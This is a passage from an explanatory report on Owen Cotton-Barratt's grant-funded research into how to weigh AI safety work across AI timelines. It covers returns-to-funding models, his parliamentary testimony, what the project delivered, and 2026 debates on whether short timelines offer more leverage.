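The other piece was a mathematical model by Max Dalton of how additional money and researchers lead to progress on a safety problem. It was meant to help answer questions such as whether strategy research or technical research reduces existential risk more per unit of money. Of the project's outputs, it is the closest match to the promised cost-effectiveness model. FLI says it worked best for technical research, where feedback is clearer, but gives no equations or results, so it is also one of the hardest outputs to assess.

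Dalton also wrote about diminishing returns for charities in general. *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (Dalton, May 2017) distinguished two ways to describe how the value of donations changes. In a funding-gap model, an organisation needs a certain sum, and any money beyond that is worth much less. A returns function gives the impact at every level of funding. A companion post, *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (Dalton and Cotton-Barratt, 2017), compared the two. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Room for more funding* summarises it as concluding that funding-gap models are generally less accurate or clear.

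Dalton's *Returns functions and funding gaps* argues that the value of donations to an organisation probably doesn't drop steeply at any point. Suppose a charity needs $1 million a year, has already raised it, and receives another $100,000. If it has no good way to expand, it can save the money and raise only $900,000 next year, leaving other donors with $100,000 for other organisations. When a reader asked why the donor shouldn't give to one of those organisations straight away, a co-author replied that this might well be better, and that the paper claimed only that the value declines gradually. The argument supports the smooth curves in Cotton-Barratt's earlier models, though a smooth curve need not be logarithmic.

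Cotton-Barratt also gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into robotics and AI during the grant period. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records his testimony of 24 May 2016. He told the MPs that experts, on average, thought there was an even chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, with perhaps a 10% chance of it in the 2020s. He said it was too early to settle the long-term questions, but that rules made now should still work if AI systems become radically more capable.

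The chair asked whether it was too early for research on checking what learning systems will do. Cotton-Barratt answered that it would be for most technologies, because such research gets easier as the technology gets closer, but he made an exception for AI because its effects could be so extreme. The proposal describes the same trade-off between near-sightedness and the value of early work, though he didn't support his answer with a model.

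The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted Cotton-Barratt several times in its October 2016 report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, including on the need for AI systems to make decisions in ways that people can understand. It also recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence. FHI, FLI and two other organisations had jointly proposed a commission, but so had the innovation charity Nesta, so it is hard to say how much FHI's researchers influenced the recommendation.

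In the second quarter of 2017, Cotton-Barratt organised and led a workshop on measures that people could quickly put in place if AI progressed much faster than expected. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) doesn't name a funder. The topic fits his argument that short timelines may offer high leverage, but FHI as a whole was also becoming interested in it. At the end of 2016 the institute had planned more research on AI arriving unexpectedly soon, and in early 2017 Nick Bostrom began a project on the options in that case, as the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported.

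### Promises and results

The record matches the proposal best on general advice and worst on numerical estimates.

| Promise | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| A model of marginal cost-effectiveness | Informal models and the 2017 formula. FLI lists no full model under the grant, and describes Dalton's only briefly |
| Timeline probabilities from existing work | Cotton-Barratt cited expert surveys in Parliament and showed researchers' estimates in his 2017 talk, but did not choose a distribution for the model |
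| A historical study of near-sightedness | FLI lists none, though Cotton-Barratt discussed the idea in its interview |
| Expert elicitation | FLI lists none. The estimates from FHI researchers in the 2015 report came before the grant |
| A joint probability distribution | FLI lists none |
| Recommendations for the safety community | The portfolio approach, without numbers |
| Recommendations for policymakers | The parliamentary evidence, which no source links to the grant |

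FHI's 2016 review and its updates for the first half of 2017 don't mention a joint distribution or a study of near-sightedness either. Cotton-Barratt may have produced estimates that he never published. FLI required yearly progress updates from its grantees but has released only short summaries. A lack of papers was not very unusual in this funding round, since FLI counted 33 academic papers from its 37 teams in 2017.

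One possible reason the estimates didn't appear is that a complete distribution became harder to build as Cotton-Barratt added uncertainties to his list of questions. By August 2017 he was telling his audience to choose which ones to consider. But this doesn't explain the missing study of near-sightedness, which needed historical cases rather than a full set of AI scenarios. His only known figure for near-sightedness is still the 2015 report's median of 1.5, based on five estimates from his colleagues.

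## Influence on effective altruism and the test of later events, 2017 to 2026

The best evidence of what the money changed comes from one of the funders, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which reviewed FLI's funding round about 18 months into the projects. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) puts most of the 37 grants into rough groups. Eight had gone to people or organisations within effective altruism that the reviewers thought were somewhat likely to pursue similar projects anyway. Another group consisted of six policy and strategy projects. The reviewers thought at least some of these might well have happened without FLI, and that Open Philanthropy probably wouldn't have wanted to fund them directly.

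The reviewers avoided naming projects, but Cotton-Barratt's probably belongs to one of these groups, because he worked at CEA and his subject was strategy. He had also started before the money arrived, since his February 2015 report already recommended better estimates of its own parameters. Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition and whose opinions inform much of the review, had commented on drafts of that report. Even so, the reviewers had low confidence in their view of the policy projects, which they had not evaluated in depth.

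No public source shows what CEA would have done without the grant. If it would have paid for the research anyway, the grant left it with up to $119,670 to spend on something else. The reviewers were also surprised at how cheap many of the projects were. These cost around $60,000 a year on average, less than the reviewers expected one graduate student to cost. At that rate, Cotton-Barratt's grant would have lasted two years.

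### Who used the ideas

People have continued to cite Cotton-Barratt's ideas since the project ended, but the ones they cite most predate the grant. On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, someone questioned the claim that a person who sees both an urgent and a distant concern should put almost all their effort into the urgent one. A commenter replied that "the standard cite" was the 2015 report and quoted its argument that early scenarios will receive less work, but warned that the quotation was slightly unrepresentative because the report was largely inconclusive and favoured a portfolio. The warning was fair, since the report's two models supported opposite conclusions.

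The Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, has a topic page on the same question, *Timing of existential risk mitigation*. The page's edit history shows the 2015 report as the reference for "basic quantitative models" of how to balance work on different time horizons, with Ord's 2014 essay as further reading. The current version repeats the report's main reasons for near-term work and applies them to climate change and asteroids as well as AI.

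Cotton-Barratt's work on diminishing returns reached people who give away much larger sums. Open Philanthropy reportedly wrote that it tends to think of returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, and cited his model. He had argued for logarithmic returns in essays he wrote before the grant, and supported the argument in *The law of logarithmic returns* with data on drug approvals, quality of life and the history of research.

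In a 2023 post, Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, two of Open Philanthropy's leaders, were more specific about where the assumption applies. They were explaining why Open Philanthropy was reducing its annual support for the charities GiveWell recommends. They started from the assumption that returns to research and advocacy, which depend on skilled people, are "more like logarithmic". They expected returns to fall more slowly for GiveWell's recommended charities, which can deliver malaria drugs or vitamin A supplements to more places.

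In 2021 Open Philanthropy used 0.375 for η, the exponent of diminishing returns, when modelling GiveWell's charities, compared with 1 for logarithmic returns. If a funder doubles the cost-effectiveness it requires of its last dollar, total spending in the area should halve with logarithmic returns, but fall by about 84% with an η of 0.375. This is why Berger and Oehlsen thought that support for GiveWell's charities should fall by a larger share than support for their other programmes when money became scarcer. They did not mention Cotton-Barratt, and Open Philanthropy may have believed that returns were logarithmic before reading him.

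Work from the grant period has left fewer traces. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Diminishing returns* recommends his 2017 post with Max Dalton alongside the older essay. The reading list for Wiblin and Harris's 2018 podcast episode, *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance*, includes that post and the 2017 portfolio talk. These references suggest that people in the movement knew the work, but they don't show that anyone changed a grant or a career because of it.

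### A donation as a worked example

Cotton-Barratt published his reasons for at least one decision. On 30 November 2016, during the grant period, he announced a donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that did abstract mathematical research on AI safety. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) wrote that he did not fully endorse MIRI's work and that his opinion of its approach had changed only a little, but that the work other people were doing had changed significantly.

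Two or three years earlier, he had thought it more urgent to build an academic field that mainstream AI researchers would want to join, which MIRI was not well suited to do. By late 2016 that field was growing quickly, and he thought it lacked talented people more than money. MIRI had candidates to hire but had recently missed its fundraising target. He guessed that this difference favoured MIRI over other technical safety work by a factor of 5 to 20, but only for donors. A researcher deciding where to work could reasonably make the opposite choice.

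Spending figures from the time fit his description. MIRI spent about $1.65 million in 2015 and $1.75 million in 2016, while Seb Farquhar's estimate of total AI safety spending rose from $3.3 million to $6.6 million. MIRI's share fell from about half to about a quarter. If returns to each approach are logarithmic and yearly spending is a fair proxy for total work, an extra dollar to MIRI became about 2.8 times as valuable relative to an extra dollar elsewhere, even if the quality of research stayed the same.

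Cotton-Barratt was not convinced by any research agenda, so he wanted the field to pursue several. He also expected companies to pay for more near-term safety work as AI systems became more powerful, which would leave altruistic donors with more leverage over long-term scenarios. In 2015 he had leaned weakly towards work on scenarios in which AI arrives soon, but the two positions are compatible because in both cases he favoured the scenario that other people were likely to neglect.

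Cotton-Barratt listed several ways his donation to MIRI could be a mistake. Organisations that train people for the field might have used the money better, and MIRI might hire researchers who would otherwise have worked on something more important. Missing its target might also have pushed MIRI to reconsider its approach, though he thought it was more cooperative to give the money and tell MIRI his concerns. Soon afterwards, a donor who compared AI safety charities pointed out that Cotton-Barratt's choice was little help to anyone deciding between MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, because he worked at the institute and could not appropriately donate to it.

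### The assumptions in 2026

In the proposal, Cotton-Barratt expected superintelligent AI to be many years away and to have a different architecture from the systems of 2015. He also wrote in the 2015 report that "almost everyone agrees" that AI was much more likely to come later (after 2035) than soon, but that agreement no longer exists.

Forecasts now differ widely, partly because forecasters use different milestones.

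- In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the milestone is AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, in 2047.
- Daniel Kokotajlo's milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In its later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group reported slightly shorter timelines again.
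- Ege Erdil, who is known for long timelines, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted on 27 November 2026. His earlier median for the full automation of remote work was 2045.
- Toby Ord, who in 2014 placed most of the risk 25 to 35 years away, now has a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80% range runs from 3 years to 100.

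AI agents already finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In February 2026, an article in *Nature* argued that current systems should count as artificial general intelligence. 80,000 Hours, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), discussed a mathematical breakthrough and fast-growing revenue, but also AI's difficulty running a business and four reasons why long timelines are still possible. Cotton-Barratt's "many years" has proved correct, since more than eleven have passed. But if the shorter forecasts are right, it put too much weight on the distant future as a guide to what researchers should do.

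His expectation about architecture was partly correct. Today's leading systems are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and use the transformer, a network design introduced in 2017. Nobody could have studied these systems in 2015, but they are still deep neural networks, so the change was smaller than the switch to a wholly different design in Kumar's example. General work on understanding neural networks has kept much of its relevance, more than work closely fitted to the models of 2015.

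### Rerunning the 2015 models

The odds of AI-soon are the easiest parameter to update. If the report's periods of 20 years and then 50 years start in 2026, AI-soon runs until 2046 and AI-later from then until 2096. The superforecasters' median of 2047 makes the two about equally likely, so p(S)/p(L) is about 1. This ratio is cautious, because their milestone is more demanding than roughly human-level AI and many specialists expect AI earlier.

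With the other medians unchanged, the results are:

| Model | With odds of 0.22 (2015) | With odds of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct value of work | 3.3 | 1 × 1.5 × 10 = 15 |
| Growth | 0.66 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The two models used to give different results, but both now favour AI-soon. The growth model does so once the chance of AI-soon passes 25%.

The other medians describe the world of 2015, so these results are not estimates for 2026. The ratio for near-sightedness, n(S)/n(L), has probably risen above 1.5. Researchers can now experiment on systems that may closely resemble the first human-level ones, whereas AI that arrives in 40 years may come from a design nobody has thought of.

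The ratio of total work, r(L)/r(S), could also be higher than 10. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor put the effective altruism community's historical growth at 10% to 25% a year in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). If safety work grew at those rates and past work were negligible, the total over the next 25 years would be 16 to 129 times the total over the next five. Human-level AI systems that people can control might add far more research in slower scenarios. But if AI comes soon, governments and companies could respond late and on a huge scale, which would reduce the ratio.

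The ratio of past work, h(L)/h(S), has probably moved the other way. In 2015 the researchers thought AI-later had received three times as much work as AI-soon. Much of the field has since worked on current language models, which is mostly AI-soon work. If AI-soon has now received three times as much work as AI-later, the growth model puts the value of AI-soon work relative to AI-later work at 1 × 1/3, so AI-later work is three times as valuable. With even odds, the model gives a higher value to work on whichever problem has received less.

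The parameters also affect one another. When researchers come to believe that AI will arrive soon, many of them start working on that scenario, which makes each extra person there less useful. Updating only the odds of that scenario therefore overstates the case for working on it.

### Whether short timelines offer more leverage

People who debate timing in 2026 still disagree about leverage, but they mostly compare dates that Cotton-Barratt would have put in one category. MacAskill and Taylor, for example, consider 2027, 2035 and 2045 as dates for AI that fully automates AI research and development. All three are less than 20 years away.

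Levin (2026), writing on the EA Forum, argues for weighting short timelines heavily. He borrows two arguments from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If AI comes soon, fewer other people will have had time to work on the problem, and those working on it can aim more precisely because they probably know which companies, techniques and political leaders will matter. Levin multiplies the share of important decisions that Greenblatt expects in each period by a rough estimate of leverage, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

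| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

He applies this to someone considering a two-year master's degree that would make them 40% more effective afterwards. The degree is worth taking with the unweighted shares but not with the weighted ones, because the student would miss the period when help counts most.

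The calculation multiplies odds by leverage, as Cotton-Barratt's 2017 formula does. It has a similar weakness, because Levin adapted the leverage figures from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 Coefficient Giving survey, and accepts that they may be totally wrong. With multipliers of 2 and 1/2 instead of 3 and 1/3, the period before 2029 would get about 32%.

MacAskill and Taylor object that this kind of argument leaves out what happens after people avoid an AI takeover. Reducing the risk of takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. Each estimated the chance of an excellent future, given no takeover, by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation.

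Taylor's result was 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, while MacAskill's was 0.044 and 0.068. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Both gave lower figures for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well clear this bar, and should focus on short timelines. Funders probably can't clear it, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before new organisations and researchers are ready, so they should plan for dates nearer 2035. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour focusing on longer timelines for work that aims to improve the future rather than prevent a takeover, because civilisation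 is then more likely to survive to benefit. They call their probabilities rough guesses and say the ranking could have been different if they had made them on another day.

Delaney explains in *What timelines to act on* that part of the disagreement depends on how dangerous AI is overall. If the danger is low, most of it may lie in unusually short timelines, and people should concentrate on those. If it is very high, humanity's best chances may lie in long timelines, and people should prepare for those. This is because, on a logistic curve, a common S-shaped model of success, extra effort has the most effect when the chance of success is near 50%, and only about a fifth as much when it is 5% or 95%.

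Delaney also argues that people who prepare for short timelines can change their plans if AI takes longer, while people who prepare for long ones may run out of time. Changing plans later works less well for movement building and some international agreements, which take many years however many people join at the end. Delaney leans towards planning for timelines at about the 30th percentile, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived.

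Ord worries that people in AI safety may already be betting too heavily on transformative AI arriving early. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five. This reduces the book's expected value by only 20%, which an unusually good project can easily make up for. Greenblatt replied that most people should still focus on short timelines, partly because short-timeline work remains useful if AI takes longer, while long-timeline work is less useful if AI comes soon.

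The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models how philanthropists should spread their spending over time and concludes that they should probably spend more now. This differs only partly from MacAskill and Taylor's advice to funders, since funders can plan for 2035 and still need to start building organisations today.

Cotton-Barratt has had a small part in the recent debate. MacAskill and Taylor thanked him and Dalton for comments on drafts, but Forethought's profile page, *Owen Cotton-Barratt*, lists no recent article by him on timing. Most of the recent articles it lists are about AI tools that could help people reason, coordinate and notice dangers. A reader of Delaney's post suggested a table with specific projects in the rows, timelines in the columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell, even if only high, medium or low. Cotton-Barratt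 had proposed a more ambitious version of this exercise to FLI in 2015.
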